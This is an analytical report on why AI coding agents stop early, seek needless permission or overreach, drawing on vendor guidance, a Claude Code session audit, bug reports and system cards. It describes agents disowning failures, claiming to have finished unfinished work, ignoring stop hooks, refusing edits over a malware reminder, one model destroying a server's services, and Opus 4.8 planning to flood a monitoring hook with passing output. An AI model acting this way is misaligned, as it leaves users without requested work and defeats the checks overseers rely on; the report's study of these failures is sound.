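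OpenAI's advice about progress reports differed between models of the same generation. For GPT-5.1, it suggested an update at least every six steps or eight tool calls. For the Codex models, it told developers to remove any request for an upfront plan or status updates, because such requests could make the model stop abruptly before finishing the work. Cursor found that Codex models couldn't communicate normally with the user until the end of a turn, and it removed all mention of mid-turn messages from its prompt. The models may therefore have stopped early because they had to end their turn to report progress.

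The guidance for GPT-5.3-Codex is inconsistent. The migration steps tell developers to remove requests for updates, but a later passage says this model, unlike earlier Codex versions, can follow those requests. Cursor's automations, which ran on GPT-5.3-Codex, ended right after a line that sounds like a status update. The updates may be connected to the automations ending, but the automations had run normally for weeks and Cursor's employee didn't mention updates.

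The sample prompt for GPT-5.3-Codex sets a higher bar for asking questions, with the instruction "do not end your turn with clarifications unless truly blocked". Each run must end with either a concrete edit or a stated obstacle and a targeted question, so a plan alone isn't enough unless the user asked for one. However, if unexpected changes appear in the files while the model is working, it must stop immediately and ask the user what to do. This could happen often to someone who runs several agents on the same project. OpenAI tuned the prompt on internal evaluations, partly for bias to action, and concedes that "in actual usage more clarification may be desirable".

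By mid-2026, OpenAI was advising developers to reserve words like "always" and "never" for things such as safety rules. For judgement calls, including when to ask for clarification and when to keep iterating, its *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends decision rules instead. One sample stopping rule is to use the fewest useful rounds of tool calls but prioritise correctness. That wording would guard against the problem Cursor had when it instructed the model to conserve tokens without specifying what mattered more.

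The GPT-6.2 guide goes back to firm instructions, with more exceptions. If the model is about to finish with a suggested next step, a plan, a request for a routine decision, or instructions for the user to carry out, OpenAI tells it to "take these steps yourself", provided that it has authorisation, and to flag the assumptions it made. Another sample prompt tells it not to "offer to do the work" unless there is no way to proceed. The assumptions must now be reasonable and reversible, which is an improvement on telling a model in August 2025 that it could always adjust later. OpenAI also recommends higher reasoning effort to help the model persist through its final checks.

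OpenAI's guide suggests one change that a prompt can't make, which is for developers to add an asynchronous question tool, such as one called request_user_input_async, to their applications. The tool lets the agent ask a question without ending its turn. If the agent found two unrelated functions called getUser, it could ask about them while reading the files and running the existing tests.

This makes a question less disruptive, whether or not it was needed. It doesn't help if all the remaining work depends on the answer. The developer also has to build the tool into the harness, and the model has to choose it instead of writing a message. Someone who left an agent running overnight would still find a question in the morning, but probably some finished work too.

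### Why the advice keeps returning

OpenAI seems to have kept encountering the problem without training it away. The first part is well supported. The company says its GPT-6.2 examples address behaviours it has seen in that family of models, and it made a similar admission about GPT-5.1 a year earlier. Clearly, a prompt that helps one model also doesn't remove the need for a new prompt for the next.

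The second half is less certain. Some of the repetition was carried over from earlier prompts, since OpenAI says the GPT-5.3-Codex prompt began as the default for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and parts of it match the GPT-5.1 guide almost word for word. The faults may also differ. GPT-5.1 could end a long task without a complete solution, whereas the warning about GPT-6.2 concerns unclear user intent, when waiting for confirmation is sometimes right. A cautious default with instructions for turning it off may be a deliberate choice, since a model that serves both chat users and unattended agents needs some default.

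Neither company has published how often its models stop in this way, so it is impossible to say whether GPT-6.2 does it more or less often than GPT-5 did. Cursor could probably produce an estimate, because Heule and Katz say it compares versions of its harness on real users and has a language model read users' replies to judge whether they were satisfied. A reply of "yes" or "continue" to an agent that already had its instructions should be easy to detect. A proper test of the prompts would run the same tasks with and without the action instruction, and count both the turns that ended with requested work unfinished and the actions nobody had asked for. The second count is needed to catch prompts that reduce stalling by making the agent reckless.

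### Complaints about GPT-6 models

Some users complain that OpenAI's GPT-6 models do too much. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a bug report to OpenAI's Codex project, lasertiger says that GPT-6 Sol ran random scripts after being told to reboot a server, and puts the cost at more than $10,000. (Systemd starts and manages services on most Linux machines, and containers are isolated packages in which programs run.) Sol was running at medium reasoning effort, which is not the most persistent setting.

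The programmer Armin Ronacher had a different problem with OpenAI's Astra in September 2026. Ronacher set up a system in which the model managed its own notes and started other agents to help it, then asked for a version of Python with two major new features. The system ran for 35 hours, used around 4 billion tokens and produced a lot of code that had no value. Ronacher then ran into the same issues when using Astra for regular programming, and wasn't used to such behaviour from Sol or earlier OpenAI models. Ronacher suspects that training heavily rewards the model for succeeding at very long tasks.

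That suspicion is untested, and one ambitious experiment is a poor guide to ordinary use. But in September 2025 users wanted GPT-5-Codex to keep working without being told to continue, and Ronacher's agent did that for 35 hours without producing anything usable.

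## The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, April 2026

On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint about Claude Code that included statistics from 6,852 recorded sessions. Few of the developers who complained about GPT-5 and the Codex models had collected any statistics. Her complaint, issue 42796 in Claude Code's public bug tracker, is titled "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* reports that it drew more than 2,200 reactions within days. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, Laurenzo wrote that Claude had worked well in January but now ignored instructions, suggested incorrect fixes and claimed to have completed work that it hadn't.

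The statistics are in benvanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). According to *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a long account of the episode, benvanik is Ben Vanik, who analysed the data for the issue that Laurenzo filed. The logs run from January 30 to April 1 and contain 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 thinking blocks, which are passages of reasoning the model writes before it answers or acts. Most of the work was on IREE, a compiler. Agents often ran alone for half an hour or more, changed many files at once and had to follow more than 5,000 words of project conventions, so the results may not apply to smaller jobs, such as fixing a web page.

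benvanik's theory is that Anthropic had reduced how much the model thinks. A model with little room to think would take the cheapest action available, such as editing a file without reading it, stopping early or asking for permission. The main figures compare a "good" period with later ones.

| Measure | Jan 30–Feb 12 | Feb 13–Mar 7 | Mar 8–23 | After Mar 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | No figure for the whole period |
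| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% | No figure |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 | 11.4 |

The figure most relevant to stalling came from a stop hook, a user-written script that runs when the agent tries to end its turn and can send it back to work. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after March 8 and, according to benvanik, never before then.

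### How the stop hook worked

The script searches the model's last message for 49 phrases, ignoring case, and each phrase is paired with a correction. At the first match, the script blocks the model from stopping and gives it the correction as its next instruction. For "should I continue", for example, the correction is to continue without asking unless the task is done. The user has already seen the original message by then, so the correction appears right after it. The script intervenes only once per turn, which prevents an endless loop but also lets the model stop early on its second attempt.

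benvanik sorted the triggers into five categories.

| Category | What the agent does | Example phrase | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership dodging | Blames a failing test on older code | "not caused by my changes" | 73 |
| Permission-seeking | Asks whether to go on with the task | "should I continue?" | 40 |
| Premature stopping | Announces a convenient moment to stop | "natural checkpoint" | 18 |
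| Known-limitation labelling | Notes a problem instead of fixing it | "future work" | 14 |
| Session-length excuses | Gives the length of the session as a reason to stop | "getting long" | 4 |

These five counts add up to 149, and the audit doesn't explain the other 24 in its total of 173. *Agent Scope Evasion*, a secondary page, repeats the counts and the total without noting the gap. The audit's day-by-day log adds up to 176, although it covers only the IREE projects and so should come to less than 173. The errors are small, but they make it unwise to rely on the exact figures.

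About half of the categorised triggers were for ownership dodging, which can leave work undone. The team required all tests to pass before the agent starts, so the script's correction begins "NOTHING IS PRE-EXISTING". In a project where some tests already fail, the agent could be right to call a failure pre-existing, and one Hacker News user said Claude had correctly identified old problems in their projects. Only the 40 triggers for permission-seeking correspond to check-in questions. That count may be too low, because the script looks for ownership phrases first and would give only the ownership correction for a message with both kinds.

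The hook also misses many stalls. In the example of renaming a function in twelve files, the agent could end with "If you want, I can apply the rename", "Shall I go ahead?" or "Next, I'll update the other eight", none of which contains a phrase on the list. But the hook would fire on an agent that had finished the job and reported that "all tests passed before my changes and still pass". *Thinking Depth Regression* reports zero false positives for the hook but cites no check of the 173 messages, and benvanik doesn't describe one.

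Other developers have proposed stricter hooks. In *Claude Code Stop Hooks as Behavioral Gates*, hexisteme blocks a question only if the session shows that the model has already collected data, since a question asked before any research may be a real clarifying question. *Agent Scope Evasion* warns that a model that can't write "pre-existing" will write something like "this falls into a separate refactor" instead, and recommends a hook that runs the project's tests and keeps the model from stopping while any fail. Such a hook would catch an agent that broke the tests after renaming four files, whatever words it used, but not one that stopped before making any changes.

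### The missing baseline

The count rose from zero to 173, but the hook probably didn't exist yet when the count was zero. benvanik wrote that it had been unnecessary in the good period and that the team added each phrase after a specific incident. A growing list of phrases would catch more messages even if the model behaved the same way every week. The published version of the hook may not have produced all the counts, because no phrase in it matches "natural checkpoint", one of the examples in the table.

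The audit also lists six occasions before March 8 when a user corrected Claude for disowning a failure, compared with 13 afterwards, so the behaviour was not entirely new. benvanik could settle the question by searching all of Claude's earlier messages for the same 49 phrases. The claim of zero violations "in the entire history" may mean that benvanik did this, but the report doesn't describe such a search.

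The team's workload changed at almost the same time. In February it ran one to three sessions at once on two parts of IREE, and in early March it ran five to more than ten across ten projects. More sessions mean more turns that can end badly, and benvanik gives no count of turns. The work may also have become harder. The team had merged 191,000 lines of code in one weekend during the good period, and one critic on Hacker News asked whether the agents were now having trouble with messy code that earlier agents had written.

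The good period is also short. Its 72 edits to unread files were 6.2% of all edits, which implies about 1,160 edits in two weeks. The same calculation gives about 14,900 edits by the team's agents between March 8 and 23. A few unusual sessions in the good period could therefore have changed the 6.2% figure a lot.

The cost figures are less reliable. benvanik reports that the team sent about the same number of prompts in February and March, while API requests rose 80-fold and the estimated cost went from $345 to $42,121. But the audit lists only 1,498 requests for February's 5,608 prompts. A prompt normally causes at least one request, and an agent that calls tools can need hundreds, so most of February's requests are almost certainly missing. benvanik acknowledges a similar gap in January, when Claude had deleted some of the logs, but treats the February data as complete. benvanik attributes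 part of the increase to the larger number of sessions and the rest to the model's decline, but the February data is too unreliable to show how large the increase was.

Claude wrote the analysis, which benvanik discloses at the top with a joke that any mistakes are due to Anthropic not letting Claude think. In *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, the Hacker News thread about the complaint, a commenter compared this to using a broken calculator to check its own answers. The objection is weaker for simple counts, which anyone with the logs could reproduce with a script. Still, the totals don't match, and the weekly table labels 1.7 reads per edit as the lowest value when the last row is 1.6, so apparently nobody checked the tables closely. The report's closing note, in which Claude asks Anthropic to give back its ability to think, is generated text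 and not a diagnosis, as is the model's lecture to janswist about learning to code.

### The decline in reading began in February

The fall in reads per edit is better evidence than the hook because it doesn't depend on a list of phrases or on when somebody installed a script. An agent that reads less before it edits is more likely to break something. But most of the decline came well before March 8. The ratio was 5.2 in the week of February 9 and 2.8 in the week of February 16, and it averaged 2.8 from February 13 to March 7. The fall from 6.6 to 2.8 was more than four-fifths of the total drop to 2.0.

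Something in mid-February must therefore explain most of it. An obvious candidate is Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in Claude Code that month. The audit doesn't separate sessions by model, so it may partly be comparing Opus 4.6 with whatever the team had used in late January. Several people in the Hacker News thread preferred Opus 4.5. One said that it made sure it had understood a request, whereas Opus 4.6 had a bias towards action and made things up.

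The interruptions are evidence of a different complaint. A developer interrupts an agent by pressing Escape while it is working, usually because it is doing something wrong, and an agent that has stopped to ask a question has nothing to interrupt. The audit's percentages imply about 97,000 tool calls between March 8 and 23, and its daily log records 147 hook triggers on those dates, or about 1.5 per 1,000 calls, compared with 5.9 interruptions per 1,000. The log leaves out one of the four projects, so the true trigger rate may be a little higher, but the developer evidently halted the model much more often than the hook made it continue.

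Some of the increase in interruptions may reflect closer supervision, because someone watching one agent will catch mistakes they would have missed while watching ten. According to benvanik, the developer stopped running many agents at once after March 8 and went back to watching single sessions.

### Hidden thinking

Claude Code began hiding the model's reasoning from users in early March. It hid 1.5% of thinking blocks on March 5, 58.4% on March 8 and all of them from March 12. The reported decline in quality also dated to March 8, and benvanik took this as a sign that Anthropic had hidden the reasoning to conceal how little of it there was.

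benvanik estimated the length of the hidden text from the length of the signature that accompanies each thinking block. In 7,146 blocks where the text was still visible, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. The estimated median was about 2,200 characters until February 8, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March and 600 after March 12. So the thinking had shrunk while users could still see it, and it didn't shrink further when Claude Code hid it.

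This weakens benvanik's explanation of the hook triggers. If shallow thinking made the model ask for permission, the questions should have started in late February. Another table in the audit also counts against it. From January 30 to March 7, the median thinking length was about 553 characters in working hours and 607 off-peak. From March 8 to April 1, it was about 589 in working hours and 485 off-peak. These changes are small and go in opposite directions, so they can't explain a jump from no triggers to 173.

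### Users who saw no decline

In the Hacker News thread, two people pointed to an independent tracker that regularly tests Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and had found no problem. This is some evidence against a general collapse in performance, but benchmarks can miss faults that appear only in long or interrupted sessions, as Anthropic's own evaluations did at first.

Several developers who gave Claude small, well-defined tasks had noticed nothing either. One broke work into narrow pieces and committed each one separately. Another, whose team had people review every step, suggested that explicit research and planning stages made up for the model's failure to read first. Their experience is consistent with the audit, because if an agent tends to stop or go wrong after twenty minutes, a developer who gives it five-minute tasks may never find out.

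Other users checked their own logs. One searched 80 sessions for the hook's phrases and called the result interesting, but didn't share it. The same user also said Claude had been suggesting that it was late and time to finish for the day. A data scientist had other models classify 118 conversations since March 6 and found signs of frustration in 43% of them. The main causes were wrong answers, ignored instructions and overcomplicated solutions. The classification had no categories for stopping early or asking for permission, and it included no conversations from before March for comparison.

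### Boris Cherny's reply

On April 6 Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. Cherny said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and that Claude might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning when it analysed the logs. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't explain the drop that benvanik measured in February, when the text was still visible.

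Cherny offered two causes for that drop. On February 9 Claude Code adopted adaptive thinking for Opus 4.6, in which the model sets its own thinking length instead of having a fixed budget. Anthropic then lowered the default reasoning effort to medium on March 3 (March 4 according to its later post). Only adaptive thinking came early enough to contribute to the drop in February. Cherny nevertheless closed the issue as completed, and told a user who objected that it looked like "a fairly clear default effort issue". The suggested remedy was to set effort to high or maximum and, if necessary, turn adaptive thinking off.

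In a comment posted sixteen minutes before Cherny's, the person behind the audit had already rejected this remedy, describing the same poor results "with max effort on, adaptive thinking disabled" and a high limit on thinking tokens. If those settings were in place throughout, neither of Cherny's causes applies to these sessions. But the audit doesn't record which settings each session used, so neither cause can be ruled out.

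Other users had mixed results with higher effort. One set it to maximum and stopped having terrible sessions. Another saw more of what they called "rush to completion" even at high effort. A third, who used only high effort, asked Claude to work through every item on a list without stopping, but it stopped for no good reason after about 80% of them. High effort is above the new default, although this user gave no dates.

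About five hours after the first reply, Cherny had read five transcripts from a user who was still getting bad results. Cherny confirmed that every request had gone out at high effort, so the default wasn't the cause. In the turns where the model had made up facts, such as the version number of a payment interface, it had done no reasoning. Adaptive thinking was apparently giving some turns too little reasoning. Turning it off helped two other users, one of whom then used tokens 40% faster, but the user who sent the transcripts soon reported more bad sessions.

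This diagnosis was more specific than the one Cherny had given for the issue, and users asked why the issue stayed closed. But it addressed the model's invented facts. Nobody showed that the model reasoned less before it asked for permission, although benvanik's logs could be used to test this.

### Anthropic's post of April 23

On April 23, Anthropic attributed the wider complaints to the three changes to its software described in the first section. Two of them came too late to explain the hook's figures.

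| Change | In effect | Overlap with the hook triggers of March 8–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4–April 7 | Complete |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26–April 10 | None |
| Instruction to keep messages short | April 16–20 | None, and the audit's logs end on April 1 |

The lower default is therefore the only change in the post that could have caused the 173 triggers. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. After users complained, the company first added startup notices and a visible effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. Cherny and Anthropic say that Claude Code announced the change in a dialog. At least one Hacker News user didn't notice until output quality had "nosedived", and estimated that the damage took a day to repair.

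The bug that discarded reasoning could have helped raise the rate of interruptions to 11.4 in the audit's last few days. An agent left with only its most recent block of reasoning might forget which files it had yet to rename. But Anthropic says the model would keep working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its actions. That seems more likely to make users interrupt the model than to make the model stop and ask questions.

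The third change limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more. Anthropic reported only a loss of coding quality from this change. Cursor had found that an instruction to save tokens made Codex give up on large tasks, so a word limit could conceivably have had a similar effect.

The post doesn't mention permission-seeking. It also doesn't discuss adaptive thinking, which Cherny had identified as a likely fault less than three weeks earlier, or examine the arrival of Opus 4.6. These are the only two possible causes whose timing fits the decline in reading. Willison's conclusion that the models were not to blame may be true of the faults Anthropic found, but some users had seen the same hasty fixes from Opus 4.6 in GitHub's Copilot and Amazon's coding tool, neither of which uses Claude Code's default settings or system prompt.

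### Reasoning effort as a cause of stopping

Lower effort probably makes code worse. In Mehta's observational study *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), most first-run failures came from weak reasoning, and more effort or a stronger model prevented them. The software company Latitude compared five effort levels. When the agent could run tests, it solved all 18 tasks at every level. When it couldn't, it solved 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 of 13 tasks, from the lowest effort level to the highest.

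Those results fit the complaints about bad edits better than the complaints about stopping. In Latitude's failed runs at low effort, the agent usually diagnosed the bug correctly and then rewrote a file that nobody had asked it to touch. Latitude's result also suggests why the lower default in March didn't affect some developers, since an agent that can run good tests gets a second chance to find its mistakes.

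Low effort may also make an agent more likely to ask for permission. Deciding whether a task is finished takes some reasoning, and asking the user is an easy way to avoid deciding. A direct test would give the same long tasks to the same model at different effort levels and count the check-in questions and premature stops. benvanik's logs can't replace such a test because the model, the settings, the number of sessions and the hook all changed within about six weeks.

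*Agent Scope Evasion* proposes other causes, including an over-correction for sycophancy and the literal way Claude Opus 4.7 follows instructions. Opus 4.7 can't have caused any of the behavior in the audit, because Anthropic released it on April 16, two weeks after the logs end.

### How users reacted

Laurenzo's team had already moved to another provider when the issue appeared, according to Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026). Some developers who stayed with Claude Code wrote instructions such as "Do not ask for confirmation during refactoring" into their project files. Wallstreetcn reports that this cut interruptions by about 70%, but gives no source or method. *Thinking Depth Regression* argues that a model is least likely to follow instructions when it is reasoning poorly, so its writer raised the default effort instead of adding more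 instructions.

Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on April 23 and promised to test every system prompt change more broadly, introduce risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the public version. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Many of them had been told repeatedly in March that they should write better prompts.

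At some point Anthropic also tried to stop the questions directly. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco quotes a paragraph from Claude Code's system prompt that tells the model not to ask "Want me to…?" before reversible work that follows from the request. Milco got the text from the agent itself and thought the instruction was a bad idea.

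## Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 stopping mid-task, and the possible causes

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, 2026, and Opus 4.8 on May 28. Users complained that both models stopped before finishing their tasks. The best evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a report on the company's tests of the model. The *System Card* lists "excessive hesitation and early stopping" among the themes in feedback from people who tried the model before release. The model often paused to ask unnecessary follow-up questions or, in "a strange recurring issue", told the user to go to bed.

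Anthropic adds that none of this feedback was entirely new, which fits the similar bedtime complaint on Hacker News in early April. The card gives no rate for any of these behaviours.

Two unsigned articles on a productivity website give more detail, but neither names the users it describes, so their accounts are hard to check. *Claude Opus Is Stopping Mid-Task and Asking If It Should Quit* reports that Opus 4.7 halted at random points in long Claude Code sessions and asked "should we stop here?" It also reports that the model showed menus with the option "pause here, I'll continue later". The article treats that phrase as a sign that the model would rather not go on, but menu options are replies for the user to pick, so "I" probably refers to the user. The menu still interrupts the work, but it is weak evidence that the model is reluctant to continue.

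According to *Claude Keeps Cutting Off Conversations Mid-Task, Users Report*, Opus 4.8 would write "let's just leave it there for today, we've done enough" while formatting a document or correcting text, then use a feature that lets it end the conversation. The remark resembles the bedtime advice in the system card, but the examples don't involve programming and no transcript is included. The article also gives Claude's context window as 200,000 tokens, whereas Willison lists 1 million for Opus 4.8.

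Named users disagree about how readily the models stop. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, a collection of reactions to the model, includes one user who had taken conversations past 400,000 tokens without seeing any laziness and another who could approve a plan and find the feature built and tested half an hour later. In Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, nsxdavid called that model "absurdly lazy on complex tasks" because it did most of the work and then documented the gaps. The reviewers Dan Shipper and Katie Parrott wrote that Opus 4.8 "hangs back and waits for instructions" where GPT-5.5 runs ahead. But when Kate Stafford asked it for help with a bug, it ran a series of tests before Stafford had taken in its suggestions.

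Some of the complaints about Opus 4.8 may arise because it is more likely to tell users when work is unfinished. Anthropic gave several models records of coding sessions that had gone wrong, for instance because a requested feature was missing, and asked them to summarise the work. Opus 4.8 failed to mention the problem in 3.7% of cases, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview, a more capable model that only selected organisations could use. An agent that renames only four of twelve files will look lazier if it admits this than if it reports success. More candid summaries can't explain the complaints about needless questions, though.

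Other interruptions were technical faults. In *Opus 4.7 is repeatedly bailing out midway through long running jobs*, a Cursor user reports that about 20% of runs ended with an error popup, which the model doesn't control. Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short also affected Opus 4.7 for its first four days, so impressions from those days may be unreliable.

### Ignored stop hooks

In *Tell HN*, the developer LatencyKills describes a stop hook that kept the agent from finishing if it had changed source code without running any tests. Unlike benvanik's hook, which looked for phrases, this one checked what the agent had done. LatencyKills says it worked perfectly until Opus 4.7, which routinely ignored it. Claude once claimed that the hook was firing incorrectly. When LatencyKills objected, Claude apologised and promised to follow the hook, then ignored it again a few turns later.

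Commenters suspected the script. One said it returned the wrong exit code, the number a program reports when it ends. Another pointed out that with the suggested exit code, Claude Code would ignore the script's output and read a separate error message. A third noticed that the output wasn't valid JSON, the data format Claude Code expects, and the posted version does contain line breaks that JSON doesn't allow. But LatencyKills said the hook had worked with earlier models, and Claude's replies referred to the hook's instructions, so at least some of its text was probably reaching the model.

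A commenter called neckardt suggested that the cause was resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. If Claude Code delivers the hook's message in the same form as a tool's output, a model trained to ignore instructions in tool output might ignore the hook too. This is consistent with Anthropic's coding tests, in which 12.71% of single injection attempts succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 and 2.34% against Opus 4.7, with thinking on and no extra safeguards. Another commenter had found that Sonnet and Opus 4.6 followed hooks closely.

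If neckardt is right, Opus 4.8 should follow hooks more often than 4.7, because 7.03% of the same attacks succeeded against 4.8. One user in Mowshowitz's collection says that 4.8 often ignores a hook about code comments, but one report isn't enough to show whether neckardt is right. Thariq, who works on Claude Code, asked LatencyKills to send in an example but didn't diagnose the problem in the thread.

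While monitoring Opus 4.8, Anthropic found a more elaborate failure. A second model served as the stop hook. It read the last 400 kilobytes of the session and sent Opus 4.8 back to work if it saw failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the hook and concluded that some of the failures didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough passing results to push the old failures out of the 400 kilobytes. A hook that runs the tests itself would be harder to get around. Anthropic calls such attempts very rare.

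### The claim that training against sycophancy overcorrected

*Claude Keeps Cutting Off Conversations Mid-Task* claims, without evidence, that Anthropic's efforts to reduce sycophancy went too far and produced a model that limits itself. *Agent Scope Evasion* offers a similar account, also without evidence, in which a model that used to do whatever it was asked now argues against doing it.

Mowshowitz makes a more careful version of the claim, that Anthropic seems to have pushed honesty and resistance to sycophancy quite far in Opus 4.8, with side effects many users dislike. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, he argues that fixing one problem in a model often creates another. But the side effects he means are harshness and equivocation, and he calls Opus 4.8 "eager to work on your tasks".

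Most users who mention overcorrection are also talking about conversation. Ben Herzog described "negative sycophancy", in which the model disagreed for the sake of it. When Herzog admitted that the original idea was flawed, the model began to defend it. The programmer Steve Yegge called Opus "pathologically risk-averse", but was using it to review blog posts. Another user found the overcorrection annoying but wrote "agentic coding it's fine".

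Overcorrection can explain unfinished code only if Anthropic made these models less sycophantic than earlier ones. The evidence for Opus 4.7 is mixed. soundtech2's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model scores very similar to those of earlier models, and that Anthropic's expert testers found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". PulseAugur's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 shows reduced sycophancy but faces subagent refusals*, a machine-written summary, reports an improvement over Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Of two outside tests in Mowshowitz's collection, one ranked Opus 4.7 as the least sycophantic of 11 models, while the other ranked it mid-field, about level with Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7*, maxfavilli complained that the model had become too agreeable.

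Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on a sycophancy benchmark, scoring 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.3. Still, its early users reported mild sycophancy. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found cases in which the model dropped a correct technical claim because the user had objected.

The resistance would also have to spread from disputing claims to abandoning tasks. If it made the model less compliant in general, one would expect the model to refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic tests for this in an automated audit, in which one model puts another through about 1,300 simulated scenarios and a third scores the results. Opus 4.8 refused harmless requests less than Opus 4.7 and was better at respecting limits set by the user. This is evidence against a general unwillingness to comply, but the audit's measures of uncooperative behaviour cover only refusals, ignored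 constraints and reckless use of tools. They don't include premature stops or needless questions such as "Shall I go ahead?"

Overcorrection also can't explain all of the complaints, because some began too early. benvanik's hook caught permission-seeking before Opus 4.7 existed, and OpenAI's models showed the same behavior in 2025. Overcorrection could have made an existing problem worse, but nobody who makes this claim cites an experiment that isolates the effect in coding agents.

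### Literal reading and the malware reminder

According to Anthropic's release notes, Opus 4.7 follows instructions more literally, especially at lower effort, and won't silently extend an instruction from one item to another. If a developer asks it to rename a function in one file and expects it to make the same change in eleven others, it may edit only the one file. That would look like a premature stop, even though the agent had done what was asked. But literal instruction-following doesn't explain why an agent would stop after four files when told to rename the function in all twelve.

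A literal reading can also make an agent obey an instruction the user never sees. According to rentierdigital's *Opus 4.7 Refuses to Edit Code It Just Read*, Claude Code attached a reminder to every file the agent read, telling it to check for malware and to refuse to improve the code. Anthropic presumably meant the refusal to apply only to malware, but the reminder's last sentence didn't include that condition. rentierdigital argues that earlier models inferred the missing condition, whereas Opus 4.7 followed the sentence literally.

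In one bug report that rentierdigital cites, a developer assigned the same proposed code change to five subagents, which are agents that each handle part of a larger job. Three refused and two finished. In *Regression*, a user of Anthropic's hosted agents describes the same sequence, in which the agent spends tokens checking the file, decides that it isn't malware, concludes that it still can't write any code, and quits, and the user still pays for the session.

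This is good evidence that a harness instruction stopped some agents, because they cited a system instruction when they refused. The role of Opus 4.7's literalness is less certain. rentierdigital acknowledges that Anthropic hasn't confirmed the diagnosis, and mentions that the company marked an earlier report of the bug as fixed in February, two months before Opus 4.7 came out. Earlier models must have had some trouble with the reminder too. The two subagents that finished also show that the model didn't always apply the sentence literally.

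Willison says that Anthropic later cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%, and that long lists of prohibitions can reduce the quality of the latest models' work. This somewhat supports the idea that accumulated instructions were interfering with the models' work, but it isn't evidence that they caused any particular stop.

### Other possible causes

Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026) advises users to delegate to the model as they would to a capable engineer. It recommends describing the whole task in the first message, batching questions, and turning on auto mode when users trust the model to proceed without frequent check-ins. This advice is relevant to several of the proposed causes.

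| Possible cause | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Literal reading of requests | Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as more literal, and some users found it too literal | It doesn't explain pauses in work that the user spelled out |
| Conflicting harness instructions | Agents cited a system instruction when they refused to edit files | "Should we stop here?" doesn't refer to any rule |
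| Training to confirm risky actions | Reckless actions fell in Opus 4.8, while early users reported hesitation | Users also describe pauses with no obvious reason, and unnecessary file deletions |
| Long or compacted context | Opus 4.8 did worse on a long simulation when it used more reasoning | Some users had no trouble in very long sessions |
| Engagement tuning | A question brings the user back to the conversation | Anthropic recommends fewer user turns, and the model tells people to go to bed |
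| Cost saving | Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort in March | It raised the default for Opus 4.7, and extra turns use more tokens |

The unsigned article about Opus 4.7 favours the explanation that the model stops because it was trained to confirm risky actions. This is a reasonable guess, because an agent that has learned to ask before deleting a database might also ask before renaming a function. But users of Opus 4.8 also reported the opposite problem. Tomer Baruch wrote that it kept creating files and running programs in plan mode, which is supposed to prevent changes until the user approves a plan. If Anthropic did train the model to check before acting, the model does so inconsistently.

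Anthropic was also trying to discourage some questions. Willison (2026) compared versions of the chat app's instructions in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. In the 4.7 version, Anthropic tells the model that when a request leaves out minor details, the user normally wants a reasonable attempt, not an interview. These instructions don't apply to Claude Code, but they make it less likely that Anthropic deliberately made the model ask more questions.

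In compaction, the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary to free up space. *Agent Scope Evasion* claims that the summary keeps the state of the task but loses instructions about how to work. For example, the summary might record that the agent has renamed four files but omit the user's instruction to finish all twelve without asking.

Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business, found that Opus 4.8 performed better at high reasoning effort than at maximum. It suspects that the extra reasoning filled the context window, so the harness compacted the conversation more often and the model lost more information. Extra reasoning could plausibly hurt performance in long coding sessions the same way, but Andon Labs measured business performance and didn't count early stops.

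Cost saving and engagement look like the weakest explanations. Anthropic set the default effort for Opus 4.7 in Claude Code to "extra high", a new level above "high", which it would be unlikely to do if it were trying to save tokens. It also warns users that every user turn adds reasoning overhead, so an agent that stops to ask "Shall I go ahead?" can use more tokens than one that continues. An instruction to save tokens could still cause the stopping, since Codex gave up on big tasks when Cursor told it not to waste tokens. No similar instruction has been reported for Opus 4.7 or 4.8.

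The system card suggests another cause. Anthropic had Mythos Preview check a draft of the alignment section against internal discussions for omissions. Its review mentions a pattern, prominent inside Anthropic, of Opus 4.8 "stopping early and framing this as a principled limitation". It also cites evidence from the model's internals "suggesting awareness of the shortcut". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable.

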